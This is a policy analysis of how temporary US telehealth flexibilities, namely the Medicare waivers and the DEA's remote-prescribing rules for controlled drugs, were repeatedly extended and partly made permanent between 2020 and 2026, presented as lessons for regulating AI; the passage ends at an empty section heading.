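# How temporary regulatory flexibility for new technology becomes permanent policy: telehealth waivers and their lessons for AI rules

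## What temporary flexibility means and which telehealth rules it relaxed

Telehealth is medical care given at a distance, usually by video or telephone. Before 2020, United States law restricted it in two ways. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, paid for few remote visits, and doctors generally could not prescribe a controlled substance (a drug with a risk of abuse, such as a strong painkiller or a stimulant) to a patient they had never met. In March 2020, the government suspended both restrictions for the length of the COVID-19 emergency. The emergency ended in May 2023, but both suspensions are still in force in December 2026. Congress has extended Medicare's to the end of 2027. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which polices controlled drugs, has written a permanent rule to replace its suspension from 1 January 2027, and the DEA (2026) presented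 it as a way to stop relying on "recurring temporary extensions". This history matters to people writing AI rules, both for how emergency measures came to last more than six years and for what was learned about safety and fraud in that time, because legislators now use similar devices for AI, such as postponed start dates, interim rules and supervised exemptions.

### Five legal forms and their defaults

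"Flexibility" here means any official relaxation of a rule, whatever its legal form. Five forms come up repeatedly.

A *waiver* is a formal suspension of a legal requirement, usually for a stated time or emergency. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, announced one on 17 March 2020. Under the waiver, according to CMS's *Medicare Telemedicine Health Care Provider Fact Sheet*, Medicare would pay for video visits with patients at home anywhere in the country, at the same rate as in-person visits.

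With *enforcement discretion*, the rule stays in force but the regulator announces that it will not penalise breaches. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did this for the federal health privacy rules, also from 17 March 2020. Doctors acting in good faith could see patients over FaceTime, Zoom or Skype, even where the product did not meet the privacy rules, but not over public-facing services such as Facebook Live or TikTok. HHS's *Notification of Enforcement Discretion for Telehealth Remote Communications* (2020) states that it created "no legal obligations and no legal rights", so doctors who broke the rule had only the department's promise to rely on.

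A *sunset clause* ends a law or rule on a set date unless someone acts to renew it. DEA's *Fourth Temporary Extension of COVID-19 Telemedicine Flexibilities for Prescription of Controlled Medications* (2025), which kept remote prescribing legal through 2026, has one in the regulation's opening paragraph, under which the whole section expires at the end of 31 December 2026.

A *deferred effective date* is a later start date for an adopted rule. In January 2025 the DEA and HHS published two final rules on remote prescribing, one for buprenorphine (a treatment for opioid addiction) and one for patients of the Department of Veterans Affairs. In February the agencies postponed both rules to 21 March, and in March they postponed them again to 31 December 2025.

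A *regulatory sandbox* is a supervised programme in which selected firms test a product under relaxed rules for a limited time. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a well-known one in 2016, where firms try out new financial products on a small number of real customers.

These forms are easy to confuse while they are in effect, because each temporarily frees someone from a duty. They differ in their *default*, the legal position that applies if nobody acts before the deadline.

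| Form | Position before the deadline | Default if nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiver | The old requirement is suspended | The old requirement comes back |
| Enforcement discretion | The rule is in force but the regulator does not penalise breaches | Penalties resume; with no end date, the leniency simply continues |
| Sunset clause | The law or rule is in force | The law or rule ends, and whatever it displaced returns |
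| Deferred effective date | The new rule exists but does not bind | The new rule starts to bind |
| Regulatory sandbox | Chosen firms work under relaxed rules | The ordinary rules apply to those firms again |

When a waiver expires, an old rule returns, and there is some record of what happened when people had to comply with it. A deferral postpones a new rule, which takes effect when the deferral expires. Nobody has yet had to comply with that rule, so any estimate of its burden or benefit is a forecast.

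The effect of a sunset clause depends on the rule it applies to. The DEA's clause applies to a permission, so letting that permission expire would restore a restriction, whereas the expiry of a law that imposes duties leaves the regulated party freer.

If a telehealth flexibility expires with nothing to replace it, patients can suddenly lose access to care. In the case of the DEA's flexibility, people in the field call this the "telemedicine cliff". Backus (2026) writes in *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* that if nobody had acted before 1 January 2027, even patients with an established remote prescriber would have needed an in-person examination before their next prescription. Sid Khurana, a psychiatrist in Las Vegas, told Backus that this could mean a six-hour drive for one of his patients in rural Nevada.

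To estimate how many people might be affected if the flexibility ended, the DEA relied on a stakeholder's summary of unpublished data from the records company Epic, Johns Hopkins and Stanford. Across 258 organisations in 2024, prescribers issued an estimated 44.6 million prescriptions for controlled drugs, more than 7 million of them (about 16 percent) without a prior in-person examination. Some of those prescriptions may have been lawful on other grounds, but this second-hand figure is the best indication of scale that the agency offered.

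### What Medicare paid for before 2020

The old Medicare rule set five conditions for paying for a telehealth visit. *Telehealth and Telemedicine*, a Congressional Research Service report dated 12 March 2020, described them for members of Congress just before the waivers.

- The service had to be on Medicare's list of telehealth services, which HHS could revise each year.
- Clinician and patient had to communicate by live, two-way audio and video. Telephone calls, faxes and email did not count.
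- The patient had to be in a rural place, which meant either a county outside any metropolitan area or a rural area with an official shortage of health professionals.
- The patient had to be at an approved "originating site", such as a doctor's office, a hospital, a rural health clinic or a skilled nursing facility. The home qualified only for certain check-ups of people on home dialysis.
- The clinician had to belong to a listed profession. Physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants, clinical psychologists, clinical social workers and dietitians were on the list. Physical and speech therapists were not.

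Together, these conditions shut out nearly everyone who lived in a city, and rural patients still had to leave home and join the video visit from a clinic. The rule did little more than spare patients the long trip to a distant specialist.

Congress and Medicare had already eased some limits on telehealth. In 2018 Congress dropped the rural requirement for telehealth treatment of substance use disorders. In 2019 Medicare began to pay for "virtual check-ins", five-to-ten-minute conversations with a clinician who already knew the patient.

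Cost was one reason to go slowly. The Congressional Research Service cited a 2017 study by J. Scott Ashwood, Ateev Mehrotra and colleagues of on-demand telehealth in a health plan for California public employees. Remote visits replaced some in-person visits but also prompted people to seek care they would otherwise have skipped, and yearly spending on acute respiratory illness rose by $45 per telehealth user. The study covered one plan and one type of illness, in a population younger than Medicare's, so it is better evidence that telehealth could raise Medicare spending than of how much.

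If Congress lets the Medicare waivers expire at the end of 2027, the 2019 rule will return with some permanent changes that Congress has made since. CMS's *Telehealth & Remote Monitoring* (2025) lists three kinds of care that patients can receive by telehealth at home without the waivers: mental health care, treatment of substance use disorders and the monthly assessment of patients with kidney failure. For most other care, patients would have to go back to the clinic.

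### Controlled drugs and the Ryan Haight Act

US law sorts controlled substances into five schedules. Schedule I holds drugs with no accepted medical use and a high potential for abuse, such as heroin and LSD, and doctors cannot prescribe them. Schedule II is the strictest class they can prescribe. DEA's *Drug Scheduling* defines Schedule II drugs as having a high potential for abuse that may lead to severe dependence, and lists oxycodone, fentanyl and the stimulants Adderall and Ritalin as examples. The assumed risk falls with each later schedule. Schedule III includes ketamine, testosterone and buprenorphine; Schedule IV includes the anxiety drugs Xanax and Valium; and Schedule V includes the nerve-pain drug pregabalin. Drugs can change schedule. In 2014, the DEA moved Vicodin, which combines the opioid hydrocodone with a milder painkiller, from Schedule III to Schedule II.

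Ryan Haight, a high-school honours student in California, died from Vicodin that he had ordered over the internet at 17. The pharmacy delivered it to his home on a prescription from a doctor who had never seen him. His mother found him dead in bed on 12 February 2001, and learned where the pills had come from only through a friend of his and the contents of his computer. She told the story to senators in 2007, and the Senate Judiciary Committee included it in its report on the bill, *Ryan Haight Online Pharmacy Consumer Protection Act of 2007* (2008).

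Joseph Rannazzisi, then a senior DEA official, also told the committee that 34 known or suspected rogue internet pharmacies had dispensed more than 98 million doses of hydrocodone products in 2006, enough to supply 410,000 patients for a month at the maximum recommended dose. Controlled drugs made up about 95 percent of prescriptions at a typical online pharmacy, compared with about 11 percent at an ordinary independent one. The operators looked for doctors in debt and paid them $10 to $25 for each prescription they approved. The doctors relied on a questionnaire the customer had filled in, and some approved hundreds of prescriptions a day.

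Congress responded with the Ryan Haight Online Pharmacy Consumer Protection Act of 2008. It bars anyone from dispensing a controlled prescription drug over the internet without a valid prescription, which must come from a practitioner who has examined the patient in person at least once or from a colleague covering for that practitioner.

The requirement is lighter than it may sound. The DEA reads the Act as letting a doctor who has examined a patient once in person prescribe remotely from then on, however long ago the examination took place and even if it concerned a different complaint. A doctor with an ordinary local practice can easily meet this condition, whereas one who approves several hundred questionnaires a day cannot. It therefore screens out prescription mills but does little to supervise care after the examination. It also excludes honest psychiatrists whose patients live several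 hundred miles away, a kind of practice that was rare in 2008.

Philip Heymann, a Harvard law professor and former deputy attorney general, questioned the bill's target. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that many of the sites were abroad, where American penalties would not deter them, and he wanted to enlist banks, card companies and search engines. Rannazzisi thought most of the rogue sites were in the United States and worked with American doctors and pharmacies. If he was right, a duty on prescribers makes more sense.

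Congress also left seven ways around the examination, which the Act groups under the term "practice of telemedicine". A practitioner may prescribe to a patient never seen in person:

- when the patient is in a hospital or clinic;
- when another practitioner is physically with the patient;
- through the Indian Health Service;
- during a public health emergency;
- with a special registration from the DEA;
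- in certain medical emergencies;
- in other circumstances that the DEA and HHS jointly find consistent with public health and with controls against diversion, the movement of controlled drugs from legitimate supply into misuse or illegal sale.

The special registration was the obvious long-term route for telehealth, but it was not put into practice for 18 years. In 2018 Congress ordered the DEA to write the necessary rule within a year. The agency missed the deadline of 24 October 2019, as the Congressional Research Service noted, so it had no permanent route to offer when the pandemic arrived five months later. The rule that the DEA finally issued, *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), carries out an instruction that Congress gave before the pandemic, so it does not fit a simple account of an emergency measure becoming permanent policy.

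### The powers the government used in 2020

On 31 January 2020 the Secretary of HHS declared a public health emergency. The declaration activated powers in other laws but did not itself relax any telehealth rule.

For Medicare, the power to relax the rules came from section 1135 of the Social Security Act, which lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) suspend many of the programme's requirements in an emergency. Telehealth was not among them until 6 March 2020, when Congress added it. The amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Authority to waive requirements during national emergencies* shows how the terms then loosened. The first version covered the rules on where the patient had to be, allowed telephones only if they had video, and applied only if the clinician or someone in the same practice had treated the patient within the past three years. On 17 March, CMS announced that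 HHS would not audit claims to check for that earlier relationship. This enforcement discretion stood in for a change in the law until 27 March, when Congress removed the condition and let the Secretary waive any of Medicare's telehealth requirements, including the list of eligible professions.

Section 1135 limits the use of waivers. The Secretary must notify Congress at least two days before using the authority. A waiver ends with the emergency or after 60 days, though the Secretary can extend the 60-day limit by up to 60 days at a time. Waivers protect providers only if they act in good faith and there is no finding of fraud or abuse. Within a year of the emergency's end, the Secretary must send Congress an evaluation of how the waivers worked. The telehealth clause applies only to the COVID-19 declaration and its renewals, so as drafted it could not outlast that emergency or be used in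 another one.

For controlled drugs, the DEA applied the Ryan Haight Act's exception for public health emergencies through two letters to registered practitioners, dated 25 and 31 March 2020, without rulemaking. Practitioners could prescribe drugs in Schedules II to V after a video consultation, without ever examining the patient in person. A telephone call was enough for buprenorphine and similar treatments for opioid addiction. Prescriptions still had to serve a legitimate medical purpose, and prescribers still needed a DEA registration and had to follow state law.

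The Medicare waiver, the privacy leniency and the DEA's letters were all set to end with the same emergency declaration. Extending any of them past May 2023 required a legal basis that did not depend on an emergency. For Medicare, that had to come from Congress. The DEA and HHS found one in the Ryan Haight Act. On 10 May 2023, the day before the declaration expired, they moved remote prescribing from the act's exception for public health emergencies to its exception for "other circumstances".

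## How Medicare's telehealth waivers were extended

Congress first extended the Medicare waivers in March 2022, fourteen months before the emergency ended, and has extended them five more times. It twice acted too late, so the waivers lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and for four days in early 2026.

| Date | Law or event | Effect on Medicare telehealth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 March 2020 | Coronavirus Preparedness and Response Supplemental Appropriations Act (Public Law 116-123) | HHS may waive the rules on where the patient must be, until the emergency ends |
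| 27 March 2020 | CARES Act (116-136) | HHS may waive any Medicare telehealth requirement |
| 27 December 2020 | Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021 (116-260) | Mental health care at home becomes permanent, with a requirement for in-person visits |
| 15 March 2022 | Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2022 (117-103) | Waivers continue until 151 days after the emergency |
| 29 December 2022 | Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023 (117-328) | Waivers continue to 31 December 2024 |
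| 21 December 2024 | American Relief Act, 2025 (118-158) | Waivers continue to 31 March 2025 |
| 15 March 2025 | Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2025 (119-4) | Waivers continue to 30 September 2025 |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapse during a government shutdown | The old limits return; Medicare later pays for the period retroactively |
| 12 November 2025 | Continuing appropriations act for 2026 (119-37) | Waivers continue to 30 January 2026 |
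| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapse during a partial shutdown | The old limits return; the next law covers the gap retroactively |
| 3 February 2026 | Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026 (119-75) | Waivers continue to 31 December 2027, and hospital care at home to 30 September 2030 |

The March 2022 law extended the waivers until 151 days after the emergency ended. Nobody knew when that would be, because the Secretary of HHS was renewing the emergency 90 days at a time. The waivers would have expired on 9 October 2023. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Fiscal Considerations for the Future of Telehealth* (2022), Congress used the same law to order two reports on telehealth's use, cost and fraud risks by the middle of 2023, one from HHS's inspector general and the other from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), an independent body that advises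 Congress on Medicare.

Congress acted again before either report was due. In December 2022 it replaced the 151-day period with a fixed end date of 31 December 2024, according to Health Law Advisor's *Congress Creates Yet Another Cliff for Medicare Telehealth Extensions*. *Doctors and patients are sold on telehealth* (Tribble, 2023) reported that lawmakers were still unsure about the long term, but the new date gave them about eighteen months to read the reports and decide.

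In 2024, two House panels approved longer extensions of the waivers, both described in the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *The Looming Telehealth Flexibilities Deadline*. The Ways and Means Committee's bill would have extended them through 2026, funded by changes to the rules for pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that handle drug coverage for insurers. A bill from an Energy and Commerce subcommittee would have extended them for two years and added billing codes to show how clinicians were using telehealth. Neither became law. Congress had planned a two-year extension for its year-end package but passed a 90-day one instead, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Winners and losers in healthcare after averted shutdown*.

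### Why the expiry dates followed the budget

Congress put all six extensions into laws that fund the government. American Action Forum's *Health Care Extenders* uses the term "extenders" for temporary health programmes and waivers that Congress packages this way. The telehealth waivers joined an existing group of extenders. The Congressional Research Service's *Expiring Health Provisions of the 119th Congress* (2025) listed them with extra payments for rural ambulances and small rural hospitals, all due to end on 30 September 2025. A bill about telehealth alone can sit in committee for years, but Congress has to pass spending bills or the government shuts down. A spending bill is therefore safer for a provision that many members support but few would make time for.

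The drawback was that the waivers came to expire on the same day as government funding. The law of December 2024 funded the government to 14 March 2025 and extended the waivers to 31 March. The next law set both dates at 30 September 2025, and the one after that set both at 30 January 2026. Once the dates matched, any spending dispute that ran past the deadline would also end most telehealth coverage, even if nobody in the dispute objected to telehealth.

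The waivers lapsed on 1 October 2025, when the longest shutdown in US history began. Mondaq's *Climbing Back Up the Telehealth Cliff* points out that the law ending the shutdown on 12 November contained no express retroactive date for telehealth. In answers dated 14 November but released on 20 November, CMS said that the extension covered the gap. CLL Society's *Medicare Telehealth Update* reports that CMS told providers to submit the claims they had held. Doctors who kept seeing patients by video from 1 October therefore worked for seven weeks without knowing whether Medicare would pay.

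The four-day lapse was less disruptive, but it produced similar confusion. President Trump signed the new law on 3 February 2026, ending a partial shutdown (Palma, *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2026*). The next day Noridian, one of the contractors that process Medicare claims, told doctors that the contractors were still waiting for instructions from CMS (*Telehealth Flexibility Extension*, 2026). According to the American College of Physicians' *Expiration of Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities*, CMS's position on lapsed coverage is that the flexibilities apply "as if there hadn't been a temporary lapse". The government's *Medicare & You* handbook for 2026 also gave patients the wrong information, indicating that telehealth would already be going back to the old limits. In April, the Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Telehealth Coverage* (2026) explained that the extension came too late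 for the handbook.

### How short extensions lower the recorded cost

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives Congress estimates of what bills would cost, usually over ten years. It compares each bill with what the government would spend under current law, as CBO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. Under current law, a temporary waiver ends on its expiry date, so CBO counts only the cost of the months an extension adds.

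CBO's *H.R. 7148, Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (2026) puts the cost of the telehealth extension at $3,821 million: $925 million in fiscal year 2026, $2,126 million in 2027, $770 million in 2028 and nothing afterwards. (Fiscal years start on 1 October.) Congress had by then extended the waivers five times, so it was reasonable to expect another extension, but CBO's method does not take that into account. A permanent law would have cost money every year to 2035. If each later year cost the same as 2027, the total would be about $20 billion, more than five times the recorded figure, even though Medicare would be paying for the same visits in 2026 and 2027.

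Analysts usually estimate the cost of making the waivers permanent by scaling up the cost of a short extension. In 2022 CBO estimated that five months of the waivers would cost $663 million. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits, extrapolated from that figure to nearly $25 billion through fiscal year 2031, assuming that the cost would stay a constant share of Medicare's spending on doctors and outpatient care. The result depends heavily on which extension is scaled up. CBO (2025) estimated a cost of $287 million for the four months to 30 January 2026, or about $72 million a month, and ten years at that rate would cost less than $9 billion. Ten weeks later, CBO published an estimate of about $177 million a month for fiscal 2027. Its tables do not explain the difference between the two monthly rates.

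Congress also had ways to offset the recorded cost. The 2026 law prolonged an existing 2 percent cut to Medicare payments into the first five months of fiscal 2033, which CBO counted as a saving of $12.95 billion. As a result, the two parts of the law that hold the extenders add $14.9 billion to the deficit through 2030 but reduce it by $0.8 billion over ten years. A saving of that size can cover a two-year telehealth extension and much else, but not a permanent extension at $20 billion. Congress also kept the effects off the "pay-as-you-go" scorecards, running tallies that can trigger automatic spending cuts when new laws add to the deficit. It had done both in November 2025, with a saving of $2.13 billion, also in 2033.

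If cost kept the Medicare telehealth waivers temporary, cheaper flexibilities should have been easier to keep, and two were. One was hospital care at home, a programme in which hospitals use Medicare waivers to treat acutely ill patients in their own homes. The same 2026 law extended it for more than four and a half years, at a cost CBO put at $3 million.

The other was a pandemic rule that let people with high-deductible insurance plans use telehealth before meeting the deductible. Its history was at least as untidy as Medicare's: it expired at the end of 2021, Congress revived it in March 2022, and the December 2024 law left it out. CBO estimated that making it permanent would cost $5 billion over a decade, according to The Hill's *CBO*. Congress did so on 4 July 2025, according to the American Telemedicine Association's *119th Congressional Tracker* (2025). Two cases do not prove that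 the estimated cost determines the outcome, and hospital care at home involves far fewer patients, but the pattern is what we would expect from the scoring rules.

### Why the current date is the end of 2027

Medical Economics' *What changed in Medicare telehealth under the 2026 spending bill* (2026) notes that the 2026 law funds the government only to 30 September 2026. The telehealth waivers run fifteen months longer, so a shutdown in the autumn of 2026 could not have ended them.

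The Senate Finance Committee's summary gives the new expiry date but no reason for it. The two lapses are the obvious explanation, and the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027* describes the benefit as greater stability for providers and patients. But Congress seems to have been moving temporary Medicare provisions in general away from expiry dates tied to the fiscal year, since the same law extended extra payments for small rural hospitals to 31 December 2026 and those for ambulances to 31 December 2027.

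The separation is also incomplete, because Congress dealt with telehealth in year-end spending packages in 2020, 2022 and 2024, and the deadline of 31 December 2027 could lead to another.

The law prepares for that decision a little better than its predecessors did. Clinicians must now add a billing code to telehealth claims in three situations: when they bill a visit as "incident to" another service, which usually means under a supervising doctor's name; when the visit comes through a contract with certain virtual platforms; and when the visit serves to confirm that a patient still qualifies for hospice care. These codes come largely from the Telehealth Modernization Act, a 2025 bill that would have extended the waivers to 30 September 2027 but never left committee. Buddy Carter's office summarises the bill in *Telehealth Modernization Act*.

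### What is permanent and what is still temporary

| Flexibility | Position in December 2026 | Who decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health care at home | Permanent, but the in-person visit requirement waits until after 31 December 2027 | Congress |
| Services on Medicare's telehealth list | Permanent | CMS |
| No cap on the frequency of certain hospital and nursing-home visits by telehealth | Permanent | CMS |
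| Supervision of staff by live video, except for most surgery | Permanent | CMS |
| Most other care at home, and care for patients in cities | Ends 31 December 2027 | Congress |
| Visits with physical, occupational and speech therapists and audiologists | Ends 31 December 2027 | Congress |
| Telephone-only visits for most other care | Ends 31 December 2027 | Congress |
| Online diabetes prevention programmes | Ends 31 December 2029 | Congress |
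| Hospital care at home | Ends 30 September 2030 | Congress |

Mental health care shows how a flexibility can become permanent while its safeguard does not. In December 2020 Congress permanently let Medicare patients receive mental health care at home by telehealth, if the clinician saw them in person within the six months before the first remote session and periodically after that. MedPAC supported the in-person requirement as a protection against inappropriate or unneeded treatment, but the Senate Finance Committee signalled in March 2022 that it would rather drop it. Congress has instead postponed the visits in every extension since 2022, most recently to the end of 2027, according to the Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities Extension* (2026). The permission became permanent in nine months, but six years later the requirement has applied only during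 two lapses in the extensions, which Medicare then treated as though they had not happened. So there is still no useful evidence on whether the requirement prevents bad care or just keeps patients away.

CMS made its own changes through the Physician Fee Schedule, the yearly regulation that sets what Medicare pays doctors. CMS used to classify some telehealth services as permanent and others as "provisional", meaning that it paid for them while it waited for better evidence that patients benefited. In the 2026 rule, CMS abolished the provisional category and will treat every future addition as permanent, as Revenue Cycle Advisor's *Telehealth and remote monitoring updates for CY 2026* explains. Every existing provisional service became permanent at once, regardless of the evidence for it. According to *CMS Finalizes CY 2026 Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule*, the criteria are now whether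 Medicare pays for the service separately and whether a clinician can deliver it by two-way audio and video.

This permanence is limited because the list determines only which services Medicare will pay for by telehealth. Federal law determines where the patient has to be and which professions may bill, and CMS cannot change those limits by regulation. If the waivers expire at the end of 2027, a cardiology consultation will still be on the list, but Medicare will pay for it only when a rural patient has travelled to a clinic to take the video call.

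CMS's regulations can still reduce the effects of a lapse. Its *Telehealth FAQ* (2025) told rural health clinics and federally supported health centres that they could bill for remote visits other than mental health care until 31 December 2026, a date CMS had set itself. They therefore had a source of payment in early 2026 that did not depend on Congress. Hospitals had no such protection, and the same document warned them that from 31 January they could no longer bill for certain services their staff provided remotely to patients at home.

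CMS, like Congress, has postponed planned changes. It had intended to stop paying for remote patient monitoring provided by outside companies. In this kind of monitoring, devices at home send readings such as blood pressure to a clinician. *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in November 2026, after protests from the virtual care industry, the agency delayed the change until 2029.

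### MedPAC's advice to wait for evidence

MedPAC suggested that Congress continue the waivers for up to about two years after the emergency to gather evidence. A large bipartisan group of lawmakers also asked for two years. The reasoning was that the pandemic was a poor guide to normal practice. Patients were avoiding clinics, so remote visits mostly replaced in-person visits, and that might change once waiting rooms were safe and companies had built businesses around telehealth.

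According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, MedPAC wanted safeguards in the meantime. It wanted Medicare to look more closely at clinicians who bill for far more telehealth per patient than their peers. It also wanted Medicare to ban "incident to" billing for telehealth by any clinician who can bill Medicare directly, since such billing hides who saw the patient. MedPAC also worried that a doctor supervising staff by telephone might be responsible for many patients in different places and unable to help quickly if something went wrong.

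Congress followed the advice on timing fairly closely at first. The December 2022 law extended the waivers for almost twenty months after the emergency ended, and MedPAC's report was due early in that period. The three extensions between December 2024 and November 2025 only moved the end date and were not part of any plan for gathering evidence. Congress did not act on "incident to" billing until 2026, when it chose the milder option of requiring clinicians to label the claims.

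Even with good data, a temporary waiver is also an imperfect guide to permanent policy. According to BenefitsPRO's *Questions Congressional Budget Office is asking about adding a benefit to Medicare* (2024), CBO's list of questions for researchers that year included whether providers would respond differently to a permanent change than to a temporary one. They probably would, because a clinic that might lose its telehealth payments in three months has less reason to hire staff or advertise for remote patients than one with a permanent guarantee. If so, spending under the waivers understates what a permanent law would cost, and more short extensions would not solve this problem.

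### The CONNECT for Health Act

The main proposal to make the waivers permanent is the CONNECT for Health Act, which would remove their end date. Senator Brian Schatz reintroduced it in April 2025, and Representatives Mike Thompson and David Schweikert filed a House version that June. Separate sections of the bill's text, on the tracking site LegiPlex, lift the geographic limits, expand the places where a patient may be, widen the range of eligible professions, and cover health centres and rural clinics. AARP, which represents older Americans, endorsed the bill but reported after the February 2026 law that the committees had taken no action on it.

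The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, makes the fullest case for making the waivers permanent. Its *How telehealth drives care improvement and saves money* argues that repeated short extensions leave doctors and patients uncertain and that treating telehealth as a stopgap holds back the health system. The AMA also argues on financial grounds, and in January 2026 it asked lawmakers to work with the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) on a new kind of estimate that counts savings from earlier treatment, better management of chronic disease and fewer emergency visits, according to AAPP's *AMA Seeks New CBO Scoring It Says Would Justify Permanent Telehealth* (2026).

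In 2022, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget argued against making the waivers permanent. It said that easier access leads to more visits, which nearly always increase spending, even if some patients avoid a costlier trip. Medicare pays the same for a video visit as for an office visit, although the video visit has lower overheads, and the committee warned that if Congress made this permanent, the providers who profit from it would lobby to keep it. It wanted the waivers to expire periodically so that Congress would have to review the research and could pair each extension with savings elsewhere. It was not persuaded that providers need permanence before they will invest, because it thought telehealth was here to stay anyway.

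Much of this disagreement is factual. Benton Institute's *CBO Responds to Questions About Telemedicine* reports CBO's view that the effect on spending depends on what Medicare pays for each visit and on whether remote visits replace other care or add to it. The savings the AMA forecasts would require remote visits to replace a good deal of other care. The pre-pandemic study of California public employees supports the committee's position, at least for respiratory illness. The AMA also represents people Medicare pays for these visits, so its forecast needs independent support.

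The committee's argument for periodic expiry depends on Congress reviewing the evidence at each deadline, but in December 2024, March 2025 and November 2025 Congress was mostly trying to keep the government open. The Congressional Research Service's *Expiring Health Provisions* (2026) describes the choice of an expiry date as a trade-off between frequent review and stability, but Medicare's telehealth rules had neither during those eleven months.

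Some proposals fall in between. According to the committee's later paper, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, proposes permanence only for telehealth that clearly benefits patients without adding much cost, and wants CMS to study new ways of paying for the rest. The Niskanen Center, another think tank, would have Medicare pay less for a telehealth visit than for one in person. Either approach would reduce the cost that makes full permanence hard to pass, but Congress has adopted neither. In June 2026, eighteen months before the old limits return, ATA Action, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, met with 35 congressional offices to press for permanent access.

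## How remote prescribing of controlled drugs became permanent

The DEA renewed its pandemic flexibility four times and, unlike Congress with the Medicare waivers, never let it lapse. Renewal was easier for the DEA because it needed only the agreement of HHS, not votes, a budget offset or a place in a spending bill. The permanent rule was much harder to produce. The DEA published its first proposals in March 2023 and the final rule on 2 December 2026.

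| Date | Action | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2020 | Two letters to registered practitioners | Remote prescribing in Schedules II to V without an in-person examination, for the length of the emergency |
| 1 March 2023 | Two proposed rules | Part of the flexibility would become permanent |
| 10 May 2023 | First extension | To 11 November 2023, plus a further year for existing patients |
| 10 October 2023 | Second extension | To 31 December 2024 for all patients |
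| 19 November 2024 | Third extension | To 31 December 2025 |
| 17 January 2025 | Proposed special registration, and final rules on buprenorphine and veterans' care | The two final rules start on 31 December 2025, after two postponements |
| 31 December 2025 | Fourth extension | To 31 December 2026 |
| 2 December 2026 | Final rule on special registration | In force from 1 January 2027; the temporary authority continues to 15 August 2027 |

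### The 2023 proposals and a phase-out that never happened

On 1 March 2023, ten weeks before the emergency ended, the DEA and HHS proposed two rules, one for controlled drugs in general and one for buprenorphine. Both would have made part of the flexibility permanent through the Ryan Haight Act's exception for "other circumstances". The public had 30 days to respond and sent 38,369 comments, of which the DEA counted 35,454 on the general proposal and 2,915 on the buprenorphine proposal.

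Many of the critics objected to the agencies' plan to bring back the in-person evaluation. According to the law firm McDermott's *DEA extends telemedicine flexibilities controlled substance prescribing for 2026*, they argued that patients who had trouble reaching a clinic would also have trouble staying on their medication. The DEA had described the proposals as an expansion of access. They did expand access compared with the law before the pandemic, but they reduced it compared with the looser terms doctors and patients had by then been under for three years.

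The DEA also considered and rejected the special registration that Congress had told it to create. The law firm Reed Smith notes that the agency thought it too burdensome for telehealth providers and patients. Within two years, the DEA proposed one.

No final rule was ready when the emergency ended, so the agencies extended the whole flexibility to 11 November 2023, with an extra year for patients who had started with a remote prescriber by that date. Under this phase-out, prescribers would have had to examine new patients in person before prescribing them controlled drugs, starting in November 2023. Existing patients would have had until November 2024 to see their prescriber once in person.

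The phase-out never began. On 12 and 13 September 2023 the DEA held public listening sessions. It said it wanted views on whether doctors should prescribe some controlled drugs without any in-person examination and what extra safeguards Schedule II drugs needed. It was also still asking what data would help it detect diversion, although remote prescribing had by then been legal for three and a half years. On 10 October, a month before the phase-out was due to start, the agencies extended the flexibility to the end of 2024 for both new and existing patients.

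McDermott says the DEA then expected to issue a final rule in autumn 2024, but details of an unpublished draft leaked that August. According to JD Supra's *DEA Announces Three New Telemedicine Rules*, the draft would reportedly have required an in-person visit for Schedule II drugs, allowed drugs in the other schedules to be prescribed after only a remote visit, and limited telemedicine to half of a provider's prescribing. In November the agencies extended the flexibility again, through the end of 2025, to give the DEA more time.

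### The January 2025 proposal and two narrower rules

On 17 January 2025, three days before the Biden administration left office, the DEA proposed three types of special registration. The first would let clinicians prescribe drugs in Schedules III to V to patients they had never seen in person. The second, an advanced version, would add Schedule II drugs for certain specialists. The third was for telehealth companies that deal directly with consumers and connect patients with prescribers. Fierce Healthcare noted that the DEA had never before proposed to regulate these companies. Federal prosecutors had already charged executives of one such company, Done Global, over its stimulant prescriptions.

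For Schedule II drugs, the prescriber and patient also had to be in the same state, and remote prescriptions could make up no more than half of a clinician's Schedule II total. Like the Ryan Haight Act's examination requirement, the 50 percent cap would have restricted honest psychiatrists with fully remote practices as well as prescription mills.

Clinicians would also have had to check a prescription drug monitoring program, a state database that records the controlled drugs pharmacies dispense. A check can reveal that a patient is already getting the same drug from someone else. The DEA wanted to require a search of every state's database before each prescription, starting after three years. Until then, clinicians would have had to search the databases of the patient's state, their own state, and any state with a data-sharing agreement with either.

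The public had 60 days to respond this time, and the DEA received 6,475 comments, about a sixth of the 2023 total.

The DEA and HHS also issued two final rules that day, both narrower than the proposal. According to NABP, the association of state pharmacy boards, the buprenorphine rule lets a clinician start a patient on up to six months of treatment by telephone after checking the patient's state prescription database. The patient then needs an in-person visit to continue, according to JD Supra. The veterans' rule lets a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) clinician prescribe to a patient whom a VA colleague has examined in person. The Federal Register's *Continuity of Care via Telemedicine for Veterans Affairs Patients* (2025) requires the clinician to first review the patient's VA health record and state prescription data.

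### Permanent rules that prescribers could avoid

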